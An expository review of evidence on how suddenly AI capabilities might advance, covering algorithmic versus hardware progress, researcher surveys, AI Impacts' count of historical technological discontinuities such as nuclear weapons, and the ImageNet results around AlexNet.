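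MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) listed Grace's report among the year's attempts to learn something new, but said that such research usually changed views only slightly. The review said it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to find evidence that doubled the odds on an important question such as takeoff speed.

Hanson drew a stronger conclusion from a draft of the report. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he asked why two such different activities should advance at roughly similar rates. Large companies make computer chips in a highly coordinated way, while many small groups write algorithms and copy each other. He favoured the explanation that better hardware drives better algorithms, either because it lets people test more ideas or because some known methods are useful only on larger machines. If so, an AI that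 rewrote its own code on fixed hardware would soon run short of improvements, which would weaken the case for explosive self-improvement. This explanation was a hypothesis that Grace's data could not test.

Newer measurements give it some support. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-examined an estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, and they estimated a 77-fold advantage at the largest scales of 2017. They attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between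 model size and training data. Progress could therefore come from a few large ideas and still look smooth, because the benefit of one such idea grew as companies trained larger models.

Grace's ratio has held up fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of about 5 times a year in the computing power used to train the largest models and 2 to 6 times a year in algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, software would contribute 43 to 111 percent as much as computing power, though the comparison is loose because training budgets also grow when companies buy more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found efficiency gains somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The smoothness of progress looks less secure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration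 on three of four measures of AI capability, a change of slope due to models trained to reason at length. The returns that interested Yudkowsky also remain uncertain. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found a self-sustaining software explosion in 49 percent of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

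### What AI researchers said in surveys

The other evidence about AI as a whole was researchers' opinions. Hanson had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to a conference on reasoning under uncertainty and asked a few people with twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time towards human-level ability. They roughly agreed with his guess that it had come 5 to 10 percent of the way, without noticeable acceleration. At that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates.

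Hanson kept asking experts he met, and told them to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years before, so that later successes would not bias the sample. The answers varied widely. Wendy Hall put progress in computer-assisted training at less than 1 percent, Claire Cardie put language processing at 20 percent, and Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level two decades earlier. The early respondents saw no acceleration, but three experts Hanson added between July 2015 and July 2016, in data analysis, language and robotics, reported acceleration within the previous two to five years. That fits a change in the rate of progress around the rise of deep learning, although three people is a very small sample.

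For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013 to ask when high-level machine intelligence would exist, and received 170 replies. They defined it as a system able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Müller and Bostrom published a short version in 2014, and Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*.

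They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, or within thirty, of reaching that level:

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Far beyond humans within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |
| Attendees of conferences on general AI | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
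| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |

These median figures show little support for a takeoff of two years or less, even among people who work on general AI, though most respondents thought one within thirty years likely. Like Bostrom's takeoff classes, the question does not cover whether human-level AI itself would arrive suddenly.

Two of the four groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and people who find the whole idea confused may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates but were far too few to settle the matter. Open Philanthropy considered the most-cited authors, 29 of whom responded, the only group in any such survey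 that consisted mostly of AI scientists, was not dominated by enthusiasts and was selected by an objective rule.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that researchers gave conflicting answers to two kinds of question. They expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but in most subfields they thought the previous twenty years had covered only 5 or 10 percent of the distance. If both answers are right, progress must become roughly 5 to 13 times as fast. In another post that month, Grace suggested that researchers might expect unusually fast progress before human-level AI arrived. This could mean either a jump in progress or a lasting increase in its rate.

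She listed several less dramatic explanations. People tend to be overoptimistic when predicting when a project will finish, whereas a question about past progress leads them to extrapolate from experience. Hanson asked his questions in conversation and got answers close to his own views, so he may have influenced the answers or attracted people who agreed with him. Researchers might expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI without similar progress in the rest. Both questions might also be so hard that the answers are meaningless.

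Later data suggest that the choice of respondents explains much of the conflict. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) uses a larger survey that put both questions to machine-learning researchers in 2016. Their estimates of past progress implied human-level AI in 36 years, counting from 2020, which matched the median answer when the survey asked for the date directly. The same calculation from Hanson's poll gives 372 years. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with that much experience implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years implied 24. The more experienced researchers may have seen slow decades that the newer ones missed, or the newer ones may have overrated recent advances. Two-thirds of all respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating.

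## Sudden jumps in other technologies: the study begun in 2015

Nobody could tell from software records and expert surveys alone how often technologies in general make sudden jumps. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for jumps in all kinds of technology, from explosives to bridges. They wanted a base rate, the usual frequency of such jumps, which a forecaster could raise or lower using evidence about AI. They published their first cases around the start of 2015 and completed the main count in April 2020, so anyone writing in 2016 could see only the first, much smaller part of the work.

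### What the public could see by the end of 2016

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) went online on 31 December as a list the researchers meant to extend. Nine days later, Grace described its contents as a couple of very big jumps, a couple of smaller ones, some uncertain cases and many unchecked suggestions. The researchers had usually studied each case just long enough to confirm that progress was abrupt and to estimate the rates before and during the jump.

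In August 2015, *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) offered the public payments for examples of sudden jumps, and AI Impacts (2015) set out the terms. A good example would earn $50 to $500, with the top payment for an example as good as that of nuclear weapons. Ideally, it would show more than 20 times the normal annual progress in less than a year, on a broad measure. The rapid spread of a whole category of software, for instance, would earn more than the rapid spread of one version of a program.

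At that point the researchers knew of two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. Hsu's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported the two large jumps to readers of *Discover* magazine. The offer closed on 3 November 2016, and the researchers built up a large backlog of entries to check.

The two cases showed that very large jumps happen. Finding only two in nearly two years of searching suggested that such jumps are rare, but the search was short and had a backlog, so it could not establish how rare they are.

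### The size of the nuclear jump

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would do the same work as one unit of weight of the explosive. Grace illustrated its history with tree stumps. A weight of explosive that could destroy one stump in the year 800 could have destroyed more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

She counted fewer than two doublings in the first 1,100 years and more than eleven in the single step to nuclear weapons. With exactly two and eleven, the calculation is:

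1,100 ÷ 2 = 550 years per doubling

11 × 550 = 6,050 years of progress

The exact result is a little higher because she rounded both numbers in the cautious direction. The researchers later used values of 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800, 1.85 for the best chemical explosive of 1942 and 4,500 for Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945. These values give one doubling every 605 years and a jump of 11.2 doublings. Multiplying the two and subtracting the three years between 1942 and 1945 gives about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds to 7,000.

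The result depends heavily on the assumed past rate:

| Assumed trend before 1945 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 800 to 1942 | 3.8 million years |
| Doubling every 605 years, as from 800 to 1942 | 6,800 years |
| Doubling every 100 years | 1,100 years |
| Doubling every 10 years | 110 years |

When AI Impacts left out the early gunpowder figure and fitted an exponential trend to the rest, the jump still equaled over 3,000 years of progress. It would have been less than a century of progress only if chemical explosives had been doubling in power about every nine years, and less than ten years only if they had been doubling every 14 months. Nothing in their history suggests either rate. The figure of 6,000 years is therefore imprecise, but the conclusion that the jump was large is very secure.

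### Why nuclear weapons arrived so suddenly

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gave two physical reasons for the jump. Nuclear materials typically store about a hundred thousand times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, with nothing in between. In her table, tritium, the weakest nuclear source, stores some 4,000 times as much as compressed hydrogen, the best chemical one. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to start a chain reaction, so she thought nobody could have begun with a weak nuclear weapon and improved it. By contrast, the first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined ones were only slightly faster, but then improved at a steeper rate.

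A commenter disputed the second reason. A bomb made from low-grade plutonium blows itself apart before releasing most of its energy, and the United States later built a weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the explosive power of only 10 tons of TNT. Someone replied that the Davy Crockett was still very powerful for its weight, and that what mattered was whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in the 1940s. AI Impacts later attributed the jump mainly to the energy gap and less to the chain reaction.

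The United States spent the equivalent of roughly 1 percent of its 1943 GDP on the Manhattan Project over a few years, which complicates the explanation. Grace's guess, which she called speculative, was that the war made the country willing to pay heavily to get the bomb sooner, but that the first bomb would have been extremely powerful whenever it came because of the physics involved.

Bombs can also be judged by explosive power per dollar. In January 2015, Grace estimated in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that producing one more early nuclear weapon cost about $25 million, against $21 million for an equally powerful quantity of TNT. AI Impacts later estimated, in 2014 dollars, $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent for the early bombs and about $10,400 for TNT itself. Dividing the programme's whole cost among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000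 per ton. The comparison is somewhat unfair to nuclear weapons, because their figure covers a complete bomb and the TNT figure covers only the explosive. Even so, there is no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar.

Grace suspected that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, since they search hard for improvements there and usually find many small ones. But she saw that a measure closer to military value might still have jumped, because one aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon, while conventional bombs of the same total power required many aircraft and crews. Those aircraft and crews cost far more than the bombs.

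### Superconductors and the choice of trend

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are cold enough. In January 2015 Grace estimated that the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had made about 150 years of progress in one jump in 1986. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* later divided this into two steps. A new ceramic raised the record to 35 kelvin in 1986, a jump of 26 years. By then the record had been rising by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911. In 1987 a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin:

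(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

This calculation assumes a linear trend. On an exponential trend, the second jump shrinks to about 33 years, because the record had already grown more than eightfold since 1911 and the new material slightly less than tripled it. The second jump is therefore large only on a linear trend, while the other large case known in 2015 is large on any reasonable trend.

After the jump, the superconductor temperature record also rose faster, at 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate. The main effect of the new ceramics was arguably to start a period of faster progress.

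### The completed count of 2020

By April 2020 AI Impacts had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Only a minority of the jumps were robust, that is, clear breaks with an established trend:

| Size of jump | All jumps | Robust jumps | Events behind the robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 | 15 |
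| 100 years or more | 39 | 14 | 10 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can set several records. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for instance, set one record for carrying passengers and another for carrying weapons.

Beauvais Cathedral shows why the researchers needed the idea of robustness. In 1569 it became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence by about two metres. This counts as more than a century of progress, because the average rise in record heights since 10,000 BC was only about 13 millimetres a year. Nobody who looked at a graph of building heights would notice it. The ten events that Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, judged both large and robust are easier to see:

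| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
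| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Maximum temperature | 140 |

All ten happened before the study began. The researchers could in principle have listed every one in 2015, but they had found only two. Grace concluded in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few. The team later received better suggestions and found jumps where it had not particularly been looking for them. Part of the increase in the number found came from the more systematic method, which picks out many cases, like Beauvais, that look unremarkable.

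### From a list of jumps to a base rate

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Grace estimated that, averaged across trends, such jumps occurred at a rate of 0.1 percent a year and made up 14 percent of total progress.

The sample exaggerates how often jumps happen. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering bounties and searching for images of abrupt graphs, and they chose trends partly because a jump seemed likely. AI Impacts therefore described the result as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The bound is loose because no one can tell how strong the selection was, and because the researchers examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

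In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at a less selective sample, a roughly random set of 50 technologies. He judged that between 4 and 12 of them (8 to 24 percent) had a big discontinuity. For technologies that ever have one, he estimated the chance at about 1 percent a year. His share is lower than that of AI Impacts, as one would expect from a fairer sample, but the numbers are only loosely comparable because his definition of a discontinuity is different.

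At a base rate of 0.1 percent a year, a single trend has about a 5 percent chance of a large, clear jump within fifty years. Among twenty unrelated trends, the chance that at least one jumps in that time is about 63 percent. The study therefore gives more reason to expect a jump on some measure of AI than on any particular measure that matters for safety.

### What tended to produce jumps, and whether AI is similar

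Several of the ten events occurred when a fast-improving technology reached the minimum performance it needed to compete. Aeroplanes first flew in 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. By then they had become so much faster that the first non-stop crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Grace calculated that if the Wright brothers' plane had had the range to cross in 1903, its top speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

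The intercontinental missile is a stricter example. A missile that coasts for most of its journey has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the aircraft that held the previous record flew at 288 knots. Anyone following only aircraft would have missed the warning, but as Grace pointed out, someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump.

AI might face similar thresholds, because a program cannot replace a person in a job until it has every skill the job requires. By then it may be far better than people at some of those skills. A car that can drive safely in all conditions, for example, might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts thinks this happens whenever one kind of process replaces another, so if it often caused large jumps, the historical record should contain more of them. Programs can also help people before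 they replace them, as navigation software does for drivers, which could make the change more gradual. This second objection is weaker for skills that a person cannot use through a program, such as a computer's fast reactions when driving.

Nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductors both came from new science. AI could jump in a similar way if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, because whoever found it would advance a long way at once. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things and large jumps have remained rare. Basic discoveries usually do not cause them either. Grace reviewed a list of about 70 comparable scientific advances from the twentieth century, and only a few had led to a jump in her data. Penicillin was on the list, but she found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which an earlier drug had already made treatable.

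In other cases somebody wanted an extreme result. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air. It was inaccurate and carried a small charge, but the German army wanted it to frighten Parisians. Such an altitude may have been possible for some time before anyone had a reason to reach it. An AI project could produce a jump in the same way by spending far more than anyone before it on an ability that others had neglected. This is less likely for abilities that many well-funded groups are already trying to improve.

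The frequency of jumps seems to depend heavily on the kind of measure. Grace separated features of products, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to a technology's purpose or overall value. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had two jumps in total, neither large. This fits her 2015 guess about measures people care about, although the researchers may also have been better at spotting likely jumps in product features. The pattern suggests that the general usefulness of AI would advance more smoothly than the score on a narrow test.

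Jumps also tended to coincide with changes of slope. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace inferred that one should expect more fast progress after a jump, but she had not checked the pattern carefully. A change of slope can also occur without a jump. Around the arrival of jet cars, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour, yet measured against a linear trend across all the records, it never jumped by ten years' worth of progress.

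The study covered only two AI trends, chess ratings and the ImageNet contest, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. According to a call for help quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the researchers considered Go programs a particularly important case, but they had not finished studying it.

### Objections to the evidence

A critic can dispute nearly every jump by choosing another measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, and the jump exists only for shorter messages. The size of a jump also depends on the trend one expects progress to follow. British warships grew in size along a steepening curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead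 of about 400, and the warships had no jumps.

AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by excluding contrived measures and ones of little interest to anyone, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. A more difficult objection remains, which is that the smooth measures are the misleading ones. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* gives the example of perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text. Perplexity may fall along a straight line on a graph, but nobody knows which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* similarly argued that the growth of large ships may look gradual to a historian, but the trend would not have helped the Aztecs, who could not see it.

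One reply is based on incentives. AI Impacts imagined that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would pay correspondingly more, so bullet speed might jump while value for money rose much less. The argument is theoretical, as the researchers admitted, and the cost of nuclear weapons is almost the only evidence they gave for it. It also depends on people knowing about the threshold in advance, but most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible until about 1939.

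Sparse early data create false jumps. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts thought this could easily be because it didn't know about earlier machines. Several jumps in book counts have a similar explanation, since the counts were made only once or twice a century. The robustness test removes most of these cases but relies on a researcher's judgement. Grace expected many small errors to remain but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten main events.

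The remaining objection is that AI belongs in a different reference class. Most of the 38 trends concern physical things, while people can copy software almost for free. In AI Impacts' view, copying can amplify a jump but cannot create one. A new audio player can spread quickly to every computer, but it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. This argument assumes that a slightly worse program already exists, which people who expect a jump deny.

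In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter argued that nobody has experience of developing general AI, and that a person who picks the right technologies can draw any conclusion from history. The danger of picking cases is real, and is the best reason to count jumps in many technologies instead of arguing from nuclear weapons alone. But the count cannot show that AI is a typical technology. Nobody had found anything in software like the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, but this is only modest reassurance, because in both of the large cases known in 2015, experts had recently believed that the advance was impossible or unlikely. For example, the accepted theory of superconductivity seemed to set a limit of about 30 kelvin, and the new ceramics passed it.

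### AI Impacts' later judgement about AI

By March 2018 AI Impacts had reviewed eleven arguments for a large jump around the arrival of human-level AI. The researchers were not convinced that any of them raised the chance above what they called the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies. On self-improvement, for instance, they observed that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else. Many people who had thought about the subject disagreed, and the researchers considered the question open.

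They reached this judgement when they had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, before the 2020 count led Grace to raise her estimate. The later figures weaken the phrase "extremely low" more than they weaken the replies to the separate arguments, most of which do not depend on an exact frequency. The researchers said they would expect more jumps if somebody showed that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps, or if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.

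## Image recognition, 2010–2015

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in image recognition, although one result in 2012 astonished many people in the field. It came from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's rules and first five years. The organisers gave every team about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The team's program then had to label at least 100,000 new photographs. It could make five guesses for each, because a picture often shows several objects and the organisers had labelled only one. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five guesses are wrong.

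| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall in logarithm of error | Pictures per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.45 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.56 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.63 | 28.0 |

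The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A fall of 0.69 in the natural logarithm of the error means the error halved, whatever level it started from.

### What AlexNet was

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It was a convolutional neural network, a program that passes small filters across a picture to detect simple patterns such as edges, then combines these into more complex patterns in later layers. The program learns its filters during training by predicting a label, comparing it with the right one, and adjusting the filters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers had known how to train such networks since the 1980s, and Yann LeCun had used them to read handwritten numbers.

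The new element was mostly scale. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. It took five to six days to train on two graphics processors, chips that do many multiplications at once. The historian Hansen Hsu reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025) that Krizhevsky kept the computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year there adjusting and retraining the network. The first ImageNet contest also had about 74 times as many pictures as the main earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, which had fewer than 20,000 in 2010.

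Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler function for the artificial neurons, which made a small test network learn six times faster. They also switched off half the neurons in some layers at random during training, so that the network would not depend too heavily on any of them. They measured how some of their other changes affected the top-5 error. Rescaling the neurons' outputs and using a larger network spread over both chips each cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, and changing how layers summarise their inputs cut it by 0.3. These gains are small compared with AlexNet's 9.4-point lead over the previous year's winner. No single change seems to explain the result, although the team said they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older type of neuron.

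People quote two error rates for AlexNet because the team submitted two versions. The first averaged the predictions of five similar networks and got 16.4 percent of pictures wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for a single network. The second added two networks that had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, about 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories, and got 15.3 percent wrong. The official ImageNet results list both versions and note the extra training data. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 15.3 percent in their abstract, but 16.4 percent is better for comparing years, since the other winners in the table used only the pictures the organisers supplied. The runner-up in 2012 got 26.2 percent wrong.

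### The size of the 2012 jump

How far ahead of the trend AlexNet came depends on which version of the error rate one expects to change in a straight line. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* tries three. The researchers doubted that the raw error would fall steadily, because going from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than halving an error of 2 percent. They thought the logarithm of the error, or its reciprocal (the number of pictures per mistake), more plausible. Dividing the gain of 2012 by the gain of 2011 and subtracting the year that had passed gives:

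Raw error: 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

Logarithm: 0.453 ÷ 0.089 − 1 ≈ 4 years

Reciprocal: 0.0222 ÷ 0.0033 − 1 ≈ 6 years

The 15.3 percent version gives estimates of about 3, 5 and 7 years, all below the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

These results are less certain than they look because the earlier trend consists of two points. Each calculation divides by the single improvement between 2010 and 2011, so a small change in that improvement has a large effect. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 26.8 percent instead of 25.8, the three results would be about 6, 9 and 12 years, and the last would count as a discontinuity. At 24.8 percent, none would be much above three years. The pace before 2012 also depends on which team one follows. The winning error rate fell by 9 percent in 2011, but the Xerox team, which came second in 2010 and won the next year, cut its error rate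 by 23 percent. Measured against that pace, AlexNet came less than a year early, though a team that starts behind can improve faster by catching up.

The contest's categories also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added more breeds of dog. However, Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network on the 2010 pictures, whose labels were by then public. The best 2010 contest entry had got 28.2 percent of these wrong, the best method published since then 25.7 percent, and their network 17.0 percent. If each step took a year, the jump on this fixed test equals about 2, 3 or 5 years of progress, a little less than in the contest. On another set of pictures, with more than 10,000 categories, they cut the best published top-5 error by a third. In the organisers' analysis for ImageNet, AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all categories. The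 improvement was therefore real and broad, although nobody can say precisely how many years of progress it represents.

### A jump or a change of slope

Later results help distinguish a single jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If progress had returned to its old rate after AlexNet, the winning error would have fallen by about 9 percent a year, to 15.0 percent in 2013, 13.7 percent in 2014 and 12.6 percent in 2015. The actual winning errors were 11.7, 6.7 and 3.57 percent.

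At the start of 2013, there were only three data points, too few to tell the two patterns apart. That year's contest was the first real test. The logarithm of the error fell by 0.34, nearly four times as much as in 2011 but less than in 2012. It was still reasonable to think that other teams were making the easy improvements to a new method and that progress would soon slow again.

That view was harder to defend by September 2014, when Russakovsky and colleagues published the first five years of results. The logarithm of the error rate fell by 0.56 in 2014, more than it had in AlexNet's year. A change of slope was now the better interpretation, and people could see this three months before MIRI announced its research agenda. The 2015 result strengthened the case. Between 2012 and 2015 the logarithm fell by an average of 0.51 a year, or about 40 percent fewer errors each year. This was nearly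 six times the rate between 2010 and 2011, and slightly faster than in AlexNet's year.

In percentage points, 2012 still stands out, because no later winner cut the error rate by more than 5 points. But later winners had far fewer errors left to remove. Even so, the error rate fell by an average of 4.3 points a year after 2012, compared with 2.4 before.

The whole series shows that a search for discontinuities can miss a large acceleration. At the 2011 rate of improvement, the error would have taken about 22 years to fall from 25.8 to 3.57 percent, but it took four. The 2015 winning program was therefore about 18 years ahead of the old trend, although that trend was weak, and no single year had brought a jump of ten years' progress.

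Larger computers were only part of the reason. By 2015 researchers had found that adding layers to a network could make it worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. In one test by He and colleagues, in which the program got a single guess, an ordinary network with 34 layers had an error of 28.5 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for one with 18 layers. They added shortcuts that carry the input of a group of layers past the group and add it to the output:

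Output = *F*(*x*) + *x*

The layers then have to learn only the correction *F*(*x*) to their input *x*, which is easier when the best correction is small. Adding shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 percent. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a 152-layer network that needed less computation per picture than a well-known 19-layer network from 2014. Their winning entry combined several of these deep networks. This simple idea contributed to the largest yearly gain in the series, so a fast and fairly steady trend can include important individual inventions.

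### The comparison with people

In 2015 programs beat the usual figure for human performance, a top-5 error of 5.1 percent. A results table in *Deep Image* (2015) lists a network that reached 4.82 percent in February, months before that year's contest.

The human error rate comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people learn the categories and then label test pictures. The first practised on 500 pictures and got 5.1 percent of the next 1,500 wrong, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. The second practised on 100 and got 12.0 percent of 258 wrong. A person with more practice might have done better than either. At least one of the two was right on 97.6 percent of the 204 pictures they both labelled.

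People and programs also made different mistakes. About 37 percent of the first person's errors came from confusing similar kinds of animal, such as breeds of dog, and another 24 percent came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs altered by colour filters. An error rate below 5.1 percent showed that programs had become better at this labelling task, which rewards a memory for a thousand categories, but it was much weaker evidence that they could see as well as people.

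The scores offer a small test of Bostrom's claim that a steadily improving machine could cross the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports that five people without training got between 11 and 26 percent wrong, with a median of 19 percent. AlexNet was already better than that median in 2012. Programs therefore went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years, after well over a decade of work to reach the lower level. The range is very rough, because it is based on five acquaintances of the researchers and one good annotator, but programs crossed it quickly without any ten-year jump.

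### How the field reacted

In a 2013 email quoted in Grace's survey of software progress, LeCun called AlexNet's win "the recent defining moment in computer vision" and said the whole field was "stunned" to see an error of about 15 percent when everyone else had 25. Google was impressed enough to buy the company that Hinton had formed with his students. But LeCun attributed the result to a well-established method, extremely fast code for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks.

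According to Hsu, veteran researchers were still unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* in October 2012. LeCun, who was there, called it a turning point. He had helped to develop convolutional neural networks and had reason to welcome their success. According to a 2017 reprint of the paper, the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators around that time because it used neural networks. Most vision researchers then believed that people had to design vision systems by hand.

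In correspondence that Grace quoted, Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had described diminishing returns in language tasks, also mentioned Hinton's success as an example of the "startling improvements" that sometimes occur. In 2012 he thought that the best programs for vision and language usually level off well below human ability, with important exceptions. Image labelling turned out to be one of the exceptions, though the contest scores up to 2011 did not suggest it would be.

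### An old method or an overturned field

LeCun's account suggests that the surprise came from giving an old method enough data and computing power. If so, someone following neural networks and graphics processors (GPUs), instead of contest scores, could have predicted it. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that a Swiss laboratory had trained on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests with smaller datasets. Sutskever already believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, so he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the resulting 2012 paper, predicted that its results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

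The intercontinental missile was a similar case. Such signs give the continuity premise some support, but less than they seem to in hindsight. A trend is useful as a warning only if people know beforehand to watch it, and most vision researchers were watching a different one. The contest could not have helped them, because no one entered a large neural network in it until 2012.

AlexNet shows that one small team can change a whole field's methods. Hsu notes that almost none of the leading papers on computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. But the gap between the top teams soon narrowed. The runner-up made 59 percent more errors than the winner in 2012, but only about 10 percent more in 2013 and in 2014.

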